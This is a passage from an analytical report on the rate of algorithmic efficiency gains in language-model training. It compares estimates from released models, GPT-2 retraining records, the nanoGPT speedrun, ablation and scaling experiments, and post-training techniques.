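Most of the disagreement between the fitted rates comes from different values of k, which relates compute to ability. If extra compute adds little ability, better methods must explain more of the improvement.

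| How the researchers found k | k | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| All models, ignoring release dates | 0.22 | 2.7-fold |
| Models within three Llama generations | 0.168 | 6-fold |
| Regression on compute and date | about 0.12 (calculated) | 20-fold |

Ignoring release dates makes k too high, because later models had better methods as well as more compute. The Llama comparison avoids that problem, but it uses only 12 models and its results vary. Using Llama 2 alone gives a 4-fold fall per year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold fall. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it.

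The direct calculation doesn't use k. It may give a higher rate than the preferred calculation because it follows the models that used the least compute, while the preferred calculation follows the most capable models. When Ho and colleagues applied their equation to the models with the best methods at each date, the rate rose from 6-fold to 9-fold, close to the direct result.

Ho and colleagues trust the direct calculation slightly less because so few models fall in each band. Scher disagrees because k is estimated from only three model families. Scher has a good case that the direct calculation measures the right thing for determining how much less compute later models need to reach an old level of capability, but the measurement is very imprecise.

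### Followers that had stronger models to learn from

Published compute figures usually cover only the model itself. If a developer trained a small model on a larger one's outputs, the figure leaves out the compute that went into the larger model, so the whole benefit of using those outputs looks like the result of better methods.

For their preferred estimate, Ho and colleagues removed the models they knew to be distilled. Including them changed the rate only from about 6-fold to about 5-fold. This small change is weak evidence that distillation matters little, because developers often don't disclose it and many recent models have probably trained on text that other models wrote. The models they kept may therefore include many that learned from stronger ones.

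Scher argues that studies of catch-up should include distilled models, because developers who are catching up will normally have stronger models to learn from. Those models aren't always available, however. Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude, and a developer could keep its best model private.

Scher measured how much less compute later developers needed to match earlier models when they could use every available aid, including other models' outputs. The data can't show how much compute they would have needed if no stronger model had been available. The measured rates are therefore a reasonable guide for a developer who can download a strong open model, but they could be badly misleading for one without access to other people's models.

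### Other comparisons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of capability, the time horizon estimated by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is a 3.3-fold increase each year.

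Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a model's time horizon grows roughly as the 0.454 power of its training compute. For the horizon to grow 3.3-fold a year from compute alone, developers would have needed 3.3^(1/0.454), or nearly 14, times as much compute each year. If compute actually grew 4-fold a year, better methods and data must have had the same effect as a further 3.4-fold increase in compute. Whitfill and colleagues calculate 3.5-fold from METR's data and Epoch AI's compute estimates, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37.

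Their estimate captures some post-training gains and uses a measure close to real work. But the exponent comes from only two model families, and for Qwen they had to infer the horizons from ordinary benchmark scores. If the exponent were 0.35 instead of 0.454, the illustrative calculation above would give 7.4-fold a year. The estimate also measures efficiency gains among the models METR tested. Most of those were not built to match an older model with less compute, so it is unsurprising that the estimate is lower than Scher's.

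A single comparison over a longer period also gives a low rate. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but scored far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The newer model is also much smaller. OpenAI reports that it has 20.9 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion of them for each token.

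Epoch AI converted gpt-oss-20b's higher MMLU score into a compute saving by looking at how scores rose with compute among earlier GPT models that didn't use reasoning. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score fell 2- to 5-fold a year. Over about five years, this means the older methods would have needed roughly 30 to 3,000 times as much compute to match gpt-oss-20b. The comparison can't separate progress in pre-training from the effect of reasoning or from any help that gpt-oss-20b had from stronger OpenAI models.

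Anson Ho weighed all these estimates in February 2026 and guessed that the compute needed, for post-training as well as pre-training, falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Ho doubts that better algorithms alone could produce that rate. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10-fold a year it would be about a million times as compute-efficient, although the two designs have a lot in common. Ho thinks better data and innovations that help more at larger scale explain much of the gap.

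*AI software progress*, Epoch AI's list of its work up to September 2026, has no later item whose title mentions a new overall rate. Ho's central guess seems reasonable for followers with access to strong models, but the lower half of the interval deserves more weight than the headline figure of 60-fold implies, because short periods, inefficient starting models and longer thinking time all tend to raise the direct estimates.

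### A forecast for September 2026

Scher and the critic each made a checkable forecast of the least compute anyone would have used to reach a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index by 29 September 2026. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9.

| Forecaster | Central forecast | Fall from 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 20-fold | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
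| Critic | about 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 13-fold | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ |

The forecasts were closer than they had seemed from the argument. But the critic expected this test to overstate real progress, and so believed the underlying rate was slower than 13-fold.

Nobody can settle the forecasts from the published index scores, because a score of 65 no longer represents the same level of capability. Artificial Analysis introduced seven new versions of the index between January and September 2026, and by the deadline only four of the original ten tests remained in some form. VentureBeat reported that the January change alone lowered the top score from 73 to 50 or below.

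A fair check would need reliable compute figures, and would either run the old tests on newer models or use DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on a 2026 version of the tests as the threshold. Qwen 3.8 27B, which Willison reported at 52 in August 2026, very probably exceeds the old level. If it uses all 27 billion parameters for each token, 3 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough to train it on only 1.9 trillion tokens. Training it on 18 trillion tokens, as Qwen2.5-72B was, would have taken 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 1.3-fold less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

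DeepSeek V4 Flash is another candidate. The version of 31 July 2026 scored 50, and *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that it has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token. If DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, as it did V3, pre-training took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a 3.3-fold reduction. That would fall inside Scher's interval and just outside the critic's. But both models may be well above the required level, and a smaller model may have reached it with much less compute. These estimates therefore don't show that either forecast failed.

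The July version of V4 Flash also scored ten points higher than the April version, though both have the same architecture, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The gain came from further training of the existing model. Both versions used the same pre-training compute, so a fair comparison would also have to include post-training compute, which developers rarely publish.

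## Evidence from training old models again

Comparisons between released models depend on outsiders' estimates of training compute. A few people have instead trained new models to match old results and published the resources they used, so at least the figures for the new models are reliable. For GPT-2, the best-documented case, the cost of matching the original fell about 2.5-fold a year and the compute about 1.6- to 2.2-fold. These declines are much slower than most estimates from released models, but nearly all the models trained this way are very small.

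### AlexNet's accuracy

AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown compared it with 15 later networks, most of which they trained themselves from public code. They counted the compute each one used until it matched AlexNet, which had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet test pictures:

training compute = FLOP per picture × pictures in the training set × passes through the set

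EfficientNet, from 2019, matched AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute. It needed four passes through the training data, compared with AlexNet's 90, and each pass took half as much compute. Between the two models, the compute needed to reach that accuracy halved every 16 months, or fell about 1.7-fold a year.

The result is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed the schedule that controls how quickly a network adjusts its parameters, which often made the later networks look two to four times as efficient without meaningfully changing their final accuracy. At the measured rate, that difference equals 16 to 32 months of progress.

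The halving time is much longer than the nine months from Erdil and Besiroglu's statistical fit. The level of accuracy doesn't obviously explain the gap, because Hernandez and Brown found a similar halving time, 17 months, for the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a network from 2015. One reason may be that training to the same accuracy again only measures progress made after a model first reached it. Matching AlexNet by scaling up earlier methods might have taken vastly more compute, and the 44-fold gain doesn't include any compute AlexNet saved over those methods.

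Progress was faster on other tasks. In translation from English to French, the first transformer matched an older system about a fifth of the way through a training run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The older system had used 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 from scratch with a fifth of the original compute, only two months after a major match. Part of that saving came from avoiding the disruption of the first run, when the developers kept changing the game.

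The dollar cost of training can fall even faster than the compute required. In DawnBench, a public contest, the cost of reaching ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, while the compute needed for that accuracy had fallen only 10-fold in four years. Cheaper cloud services and better use of the chips also contributed to the drop in cost. The organisers set the starting cost themselves, so it may have been easy to beat.

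### GPT-2 for less than $100

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, estimates the training cost in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026). OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for a week, at a rent of $8 an hour each:

32 × 168 hours × $8 ≈ $43,000

The hours come from a Reddit thread and a model's documentation page, so they are less certain than the later figures. According to Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Karpathy replicated the model in 2024 for $672. In January 2026, Karpathy's nanochat, a small open program for training language models, replicated it for $73.

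| Date | Training time | Cost | Test used to match GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 168 hours on 32 TPU v3 devices | $43,000 | (original) |
| 2024 | not given | $672 | HellaSwag |
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 hours on 8 H100s | $73 | CORE |
| 3 March 2026 | 2.02 hours on 8 H100s | $48 | CORE |
| 9 March 2026 | 1.80 hours on 8 H100s | $43 | CORE |
| 14 March 2026 | 1.65 hours on 8 H100s | $40 | CORE |

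The last two costs assume the same rent as the others, about $24 an hour for eight chips. nanochat's *Leaderboard* gives the times up to 9 March. The final time comes from Apidog's *train your own chatgpt* and its date from RepoPilot, which are weaker sources. That time is probably no longer the record, because CLS (2026) claimed a better result in June in *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system*.

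The training cost fell 590-fold in seven years, from $43,000 to $73. It halved every nine months, or fell 2.5-fold a year, which is the rate Karpathy gives in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). All the figures are rental prices for a final run, so they measure the same kind of cost. The exact rental price makes little difference over so long a period. January's run would have cost $41 at $1.70 per chip-hour, the low of October 2025, and $86 at $3.53, the median advertised price a year later. The halving time would be 8.4 months at the lower price and 9.4 months at the higher one.

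The later models match GPT-2 only on certain tests. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, while CORE combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. A model that matches GPT-2 on either may still be worse at predicting ordinary web pages.

CORE scores are also noisy. Karpathy ran the program behind the 2.02-hour record seven times, and the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. The average was just above GPT-2's score of 0.2565, but three runs scored lower than GPT-2.

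### Where the 600-fold fall came from

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests how the gains might divide:

- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms
- 2.5-fold from optimisation, meaning software that gets more out of the chips
- 8-fold from better data

The four figures multiply to 600. Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend, a 30% yearly improvement in computation per dollar compounded over seven years. Byrnes guessed the other three to fit the total. Byrnes says the split "might be something like" this and didn't check it in detail.

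The training logs allow a partial check. nanochat's first record took 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 10,949 seconds, so each of its eight chips averaged about 490 trillion FLOP a second, half of an H100's 16-bit peak. GPT-2's total is uncertain because OpenAI never published how many times it went through its training text, about 10.7 billion tokens by Epoch AI's estimate. Gundlach assumes ten passes, which gives 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI assumes 20, which gives 1.9 × 10²¹. (One paper suggests that there may have been 100, but 32 TPU devices couldn't have done that much in a week even at full speed.)

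| Source of the fall | Byrnes's split | Calculated, 10 passes | Calculated, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper peak speed | 6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Better use of the peak speed | 2.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Fewer FLOP (algorithms and data) | 5 × 8 = 40 | 22 | 44 |

Byrnes's split is therefore plausible if OpenAI made nearly 20 passes. If it made ten, algorithms and data contributed about half as much as Byrnes supposes, and better use of the chips contributed more. In either case, the FLOP needed fell about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, much more slowly than the cost.

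Some commenters on Byrnes's post think 2.5-fold is too high an estimate of the gain from optimisation. One lists large training runs from 2019 to 2025 that all reached 30% to 55% of peak speed. But GPT-2's run appears to have been much less efficient, reaching 12% of peak speed if it made ten passes over its data or 24% if it made 20, which left room for a large one-time gain. Gundlach calculates a gain of about 2.25-fold between 2019 and 2024, but uses a peak speed for the H100 that is twice its 16-bit speed. The gain would be about 4.5-fold with the 16-bit speed.

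Nobody has measured how much of the saving in FLOP comes from algorithms and how much from data. Byrnes attributes the larger share to data because GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the January 2026 model learned from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text. Such text should help most with knowledge and reasoning, which CORE measures. nanochat's later records partly support this. In March, a switch to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, accounted for most of the drop from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. Karpathy had previously tried three other datasets, and all made the results worse.

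### The nanoGPT speed contest

The nanoGPT contest keeps hardware and data fixed, so any gain has to come from the training method. Entrants compete to set the record for the fastest training of a language model on eight H100 chips, using text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. A run finishes when the model's loss on text held back from training falls to 3.28. In the main contest, the model can use no more than about 124 million parameters for each token, the size of the smallest GPT-2.

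METR (2026) counts 77 NanoGPT speedrun records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The record had reached three minutes by January 2025 but then hardly moved until July (*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*).

A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.6-fold a year, but Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2's release and gets only 1.6-fold a year. The contest began with a program that Karpathy wrote in 2024 to train a model much like GPT-2, so entrants could first add methods published since 2019. METR's classification supports this reading. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries multiplied training speed by 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas by a further 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest by only 1.6, or about 1.3-fold a year.

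Nearly all of the gain came from using fewer FLOP. Gundlach asked AI models to estimate the FLOP and training tokens used for each record, and found that everything else, such as keeping the chips busier, made training only about 1.1 times as fast over the whole contest. Such gains could be larger in other cases. The 2024 program already used highly optimised software, so most of the gains from replacing GPT-2's inefficient setup came before the contest started.

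Changes to the network's design, such as new activation functions (which determine how a unit responds to its input) and shortcuts between layers, made the largest contribution. Muon, a new optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters after each batch of text), was also important. Many contributions were simpler. One entrant cut the training time substantially by adopting a newly released library for attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. METR rates the changes by originality and finds that those rated shallow or moderate together account for 21-fold of the 31-fold gain. Both METR's classification and Gundlach's relied on an AI model's judgement, and Gundlach's assigned each record to a single category even if the record combined several changes.

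Estimates of the full gain since 2019 are much less certain. METR notes that Parker Whitfill, who also wrote the critique of statistical fits, gets a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware, while Gundlach gets a roughly 75-fold cost reduction. Both find that the FLOP needed fell 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Whitfill's total includes gains from lower precision and faster software, which Gundlach thinks were smaller.

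### Adding better data

Because the contest fixes the training data, Gundlach estimates the effect of data from Karpathy's replications. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag using fewer than 10 billion training tokens, while OpenAI may have used roughly 100 billion. Multiplying this tenfold saving by the contest's 30-fold gain gives a total gain of 300-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year.

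That rate is probably too high for the largest GPT-2. Karpathy's replication of that version needed up to 30 billion tokens, so the saving was only three- to fourfold, and the combined rate would be about 1.9-fold a year. The rate seems lower still based on the nanochat logs, where the saving in FLOP was 22- to 44-fold even though nanochat used better data and many of the contest's methods. If all of the later improvement to 1.65 hours came from using fewer FLOP, the saving would rise to between 41- and 82-fold, or 1.7- to 1.9-fold a year.

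Better text also doesn't account for all of the tenfold saving. OpenAI trained on a fairly small collection of text many times over, while Karpathy used fresh text throughout and chose a better balance of model size and data. Gundlach suspects that quality alone, with the amount of text held fixed, accounted for only a two- to fourfold saving. Results on HellaSwag may exaggerate even that, because educational text could be unusually good preparation for the benchmark.

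### Transfer to larger models

The contest rewards anything that speeds up one small model on one machine. Some entries adjust settings that work only at that size, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the innovations are unlikely to scale. Some of the contest's methods didn't help when Karpathy tried them in nanochat, and a batch size (the amount of text used for each adjustment of the parameters) chosen on a 12-layer model was too small for a 26-layer one. Karpathy therefore accepts a change only if it works for models with different numbers of layers.

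Other gains do transfer to larger models. The contest has a second track for a 350-million-parameter model, where most of the progress came from methods developed for the smaller one. Gundlach finds similar but slightly smaller gains at 1.5 billion parameters. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 have used Muon to train much larger models.

But even the largest of these experiments is tiny. Grok 4 took roughly 12 million times as much compute as nanochat's first record. Gundlach's contest data also contain no clear example of an innovation whose benefit depends strongly on scale, the kind that Gundlach and colleagues credit with most of the historical gain. The contest's slow rate of progress is therefore compatible with much faster progress in large training runs, and is better evidence of how much someone with a small budget can save.

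Record times also don't include the time spent searching for better methods. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had AI agents work on a version of the contest where only the optimiser can change, and published about 10,000 run logs from the attempt.

### Few repeats above GPT-2

GPT-3 and later models have no well-known series of repeats like GPT-2's, partly because each attempt would cost so much. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 7,300 times as much as the first record for Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), which is meant for budgets under $1,000. At the same cost per FLOP, training GPT-3 would cost about $530,000. Modern methods should reduce that considerably, but hobbyists couldn't afford dozens of attempts at even a tenth of the price.

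The closest case with a recorded cost is Meta's $1.98 million run for OPT-175B, a 2022 model with as many parameters as GPT-3. Calculating how fast the cost fell would require at least one more run that reached the same performance at a different date and whose cost was recorded equally well.

Without such repeated training runs, it would be risky to assume that an old level of capability gets cheaper for every developer to reach. A commenter on Byrnes's post compared three families of models on HellaSwag. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, needed about ten times as much compute as DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 to reach the same score. Byrnes replies that better data could explain the gap, because DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books, but that DeepMind may also have had better methods. The later developers used more compute even though they had two more years of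 published research to draw on.

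## Experiments that trace efficiency gains to particular innovations

Retraining an old model shows how much compute developers now save, but rarely which changes produced the saving. To find out, researchers can run an ablation, in which they put the older version of one component back into a modern model and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. They can also run a scaling experiment, in which they train the old and new designs at several sizes and compare how steeply the loss falls as compute increases. If the slopes are the same, the new design saves the same proportion of compute at every budget, and if the new design's slope is steeper, that proportion grows with the budget.

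Gundlach and colleagues did both, to see what could explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues inferred for the decade to 2023. They conclude that most of the gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. The experiments were small, and the final runs took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips.

### Removing one component at a time

The ablations used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. For each change, the researchers tried at least three learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), since an unsuitable rate can make a good component look bad. They then compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

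| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each attention step instead of after it (normalisation) | 1.87 |
| AdamW in place of SGD, an older optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position in place of the 2017 method | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function in place of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

The combined gain from these changes is smaller than the product of their individual gains. Multiplying those gains by the gain from replacing the older LSTM network with an early transformer predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the researchers measured 7.9-fold. For four changes made to transformers since 2017, they predicted 3.55-fold and measured 1.33-fold. This is probably because the parts of a design suit each other, so an old component does worse in a modern model than it did in its original one. The size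 of the shortfall is less certain, because estimating the gains from individual training runs instead of fitted lines gives 5.9-fold rather than 7.9-fold in the first comparison and 2.7-fold rather than 1.33-fold in the second.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* instead added newer components to a plain GPT-2-style model. At about 50 million parameters, normalisation and rotary encoding improved efficiency by factors of 1.84 and 1.87. Adding FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, brought the combined gain to 3.48, close to the product of the three individual gains. Multiplying individual gains may therefore estimate the combined gain better when improvements are added to an old design than when they are removed from a new one, though three components are limited evidence.

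At about 110 million parameters, the same package gave a gain of only 1.80. The drop counts against the study's classification of all three components as equally useful at every scale, but two model sizes can't establish a trend. The study also tested two less resource-intensive forms of attention that were expected to help mainly at large scale. Their gains rose from 0.67 and 0.52 in the smaller model to 0.93 and 0.96 in the larger, where they reduced efficiency only slightly. This result is doubtful, because in the larger model both reached a lower loss than the baseline in the same number of steps, which by the study's definition should mean a gain of at least 1.

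### From LSTMs to transformers

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. In a transformer, each token can draw directly on any earlier token in the passage, and the chips can process all the tokens of a training passage at once. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* stresses this parallel processing, which saves time but not FLOP. Direct access to earlier text more plausibly explains a saving in FLOP.

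Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same text, tuning the learning rates separately. They subtracted an assumed floor of 1.9 from each loss and fitted the rest to A × C^(−α).

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Early-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

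Setting the losses of the LSTM and the early-style transformer equal shows how many times more compute the LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with C FLOP:

gain(C) = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 0.000077 × C^0.328

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage. It is about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, 29-fold at 10¹⁷ and 1,400-fold at 1.3 × 10²², the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. The two transformers have nearly the same slope, as do transformers trained with AdamW and SGD, which suggests that the benefit of each of those changes is about the same at every scale.

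Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at about 77-fold for the budgets of 2017. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* estimates 20- to 50-fold from the translation results in the original transformer paper, where the first transformer beat a system that had used 23 times as much compute and a larger version matched one that had used 52 times as much. The two estimates agree reasonably well given their different tasks and methods, and both are far below the gain claimed for 2023.

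### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

The other change whose benefit grows with scale is the better balance between parameters and training data. Kaplan and colleagues' advice implies that parameters should grow as the 0.73 power of compute and training tokens only as the 0.27 power. Later researchers traced the error in this advice to the small models in the original experiments, a parameter count that left out some parameters, and a warm-up period of the same length for every run.

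To calculate the effect of the mistake, Gundlach and colleagues assume that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss is correct and work out what a developer would get by following each recipe. The results at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP are as follows.

| Recipe | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for limited size | Penalty for limited data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.093 | 0.433 | 0.526 |
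| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 0.195 | 0.236 | 0.431 |

The Kaplan recipe gives a model that is much too large for its data. With the right balance, reducing the total penalty by a factor of x takes x^6.5 times as much compute, so the gain is (0.526/0.431)^6.5, or about 3.7-fold.

The same formula gives a gain of only 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP but about 18-fold at 10²⁴. The mistake therefore wasted little compute at the scale where researchers first tested the advice, but wasted far more as training budgets grew.

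Developers may not have followed the Kaplan recipe so literally, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. At GPT-3's budget, following it would have taken about 11 times as much compute as needed. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on more data than the recipe implies, and by the same formula used about three times as much as needed.

### Extrapolating to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues divide the total gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP into three parts:

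- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with transformers that follow the Kaplan recipe
- 3.7-fold from correcting the recipe
- 2.6-fold from changes that they treat as equally useful at every scale

The last part combines the 1.33-fold gain from newer components with a 2-fold gain from mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. The 2-fold figure comes from other studies. The three parts multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this total. The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000, and better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations might explain the difference.

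The experiments support a much smaller gain than the total. All the runs used under 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs in the first version used under 10¹⁷, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, the fitted lines give the transformer a 29-fold advantage. The remaining factor of almost 50 comes from extrapolating the lines over five more powers of ten in compute. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic and points out that the way gains depend on scale might change at larger scales.

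Small errors in the slopes greatly change the total over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the slopes by 25% in each direction while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value. The total then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or about 1.8- to 2.6-fold a year. When they held the constant A fixed instead, the total ranged from 17-fold to over 2 million-fold, but that test exaggerates the uncertainty because it also changes the predicted losses at the sizes they trained.

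The published slopes have the same problem on a smaller scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 as negligible. If the difference is real and persists, the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 3,600-fold, and the total with mixture of experts is about 7,200-fold, twice the published figure.

Tuning is another source of error, because researchers have spent years finding good settings for large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. When Gundlach and colleagues removed dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted line, that equals the gain from using about eight times the compute, as much as all the tested changes together. Another overlooked setting could shrink the transformer's lead, especially if it mattered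 more for larger LSTMs.

The paper's total fell from about 21,400-fold in the first version, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports, to 6,930-fold in a 2026 conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the compute budget. According to MIT FutureTech, the first version extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which on the current slopes raises the transformer's advantage by a factor of about 2.5. Revised fits and assumptions must account for the rest.

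The finding that the transformer gains more from scale than the LSTM is fairly secure within the range tested. The 3,360-fold total is a plausible scenario, but it could be off by more than a factor of ten.

### The choice of reference model

When gains depend on scale, the yearly rate also depends on which older design researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern transformers with mixture of experts, identical except that each is trained on a larger budget than the last. Their efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but shows no growth relative to ordinary "dense" transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, because that gain is 2-fold at every scale.

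The 63% comes from growth in training compute. Compute budgets for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows roughly as the cube root of compute. The cube root of 4.1 is 1.6, so the advantage grew by about 60% a year.

The right baseline for measuring the savings in matching an old model is the method its developers used. GPT-3 was already a transformer, so the advantage of transformers over LSTMs doesn't reduce the compute needed to match it. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, rebalancing parameters and data could cut that compute about 3-fold, newer components 1.33-fold, and mixture of experts 2-fold. Together, these give an 8-fold reduction between 2020 and 2023, or 2-fold a year, before any gain from better data or post-training.

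*Rethinking LLM Advancement* may underestimate the compute saved by mixture of experts. It estimates a 7- to 11-fold saving, but the higher figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours with Llama 3.1-405B's, and those models differ in many other ways. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain grew with compute. Their estimates differ in size, but if the gain does grow with compute, this innovation is also more useful at larger compute budgets.

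### Smaller gains on small budgets

Developers with small compute budgets have gained much less from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that ten years of Moore's law would give. Forethought, using the first version of their paper, found that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 when measured at compute budgets that grew over time, doubling about every 7 months. At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the transformer.

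At $2 per chip-hour and a third of an H100's peak speed, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP costs only about $22,000. A university with a million dollars can therefore use far more compute than the 2023 budget in the extrapolation, and gets the full benefit of the transformer. Those small enough to be at a disadvantage are hobbyists and anyone trying to use a future innovation that helps only at budgets they can't afford.

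Small developers may also have trouble finding such innovations. A method that wastes compute in a small test could save compute in a large run, and only developers who can afford the large run would find this out.

### Gains after pre-training

All these experiments measure gains in pre-training. Davidson and colleagues instead estimated the compute-equivalent gains of techniques that improve a finished model. They relied on published scores rather than running experiments, so many of their figures are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and maths. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was over 20-fold.

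| Technique | Gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of use, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on some tests | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| Showing a few solved examples | over 26 on one set of tests | none | 5–50 |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a second model | over 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200 |
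| Choosing among thousands of programs (AlphaCode) | about 6 on a coding test | about 0.45% | under 2 |

Most of the gains are between 5- and 30-fold, but only on particular tasks. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human examples and preferences, gained over 3,900-fold at following instructions but nothing on many other language tests. Nobody knows how far the gains add up when developers combine techniques. Some gains also depend on a model's size. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, usually helps larger models more.

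The biggest recent change in post-training is the training of reasoning models. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain by fitting a curve relating the pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their benchmark scores. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1, its probable successor with reasoning training. Across three tests and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times as much compute, with a central value of around 10.

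A comparison of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet suggests that reasoning training and longer thinking contribute about equally, each worth roughly a 3-fold saving in training compute. The saving from reasoning training is permanent, but developers have to spend extra compute on every answer to get the rest. Extended thinking increased Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10- to 20-fold. The split assumes that Claude 3.7 is just Claude 3.5 with reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed.

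The 10-fold figure applies best to maths and science. Reasoning models did no better than their counterparts on about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked, and showed little gain in creative writing. Very small models may also benefit less, because reinforcement learning can only reward what a model sometimes gets right. Forethought cites evidence that small models stop improving much earlier, but considers it inconclusive.

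### Amodei's fourfold claim

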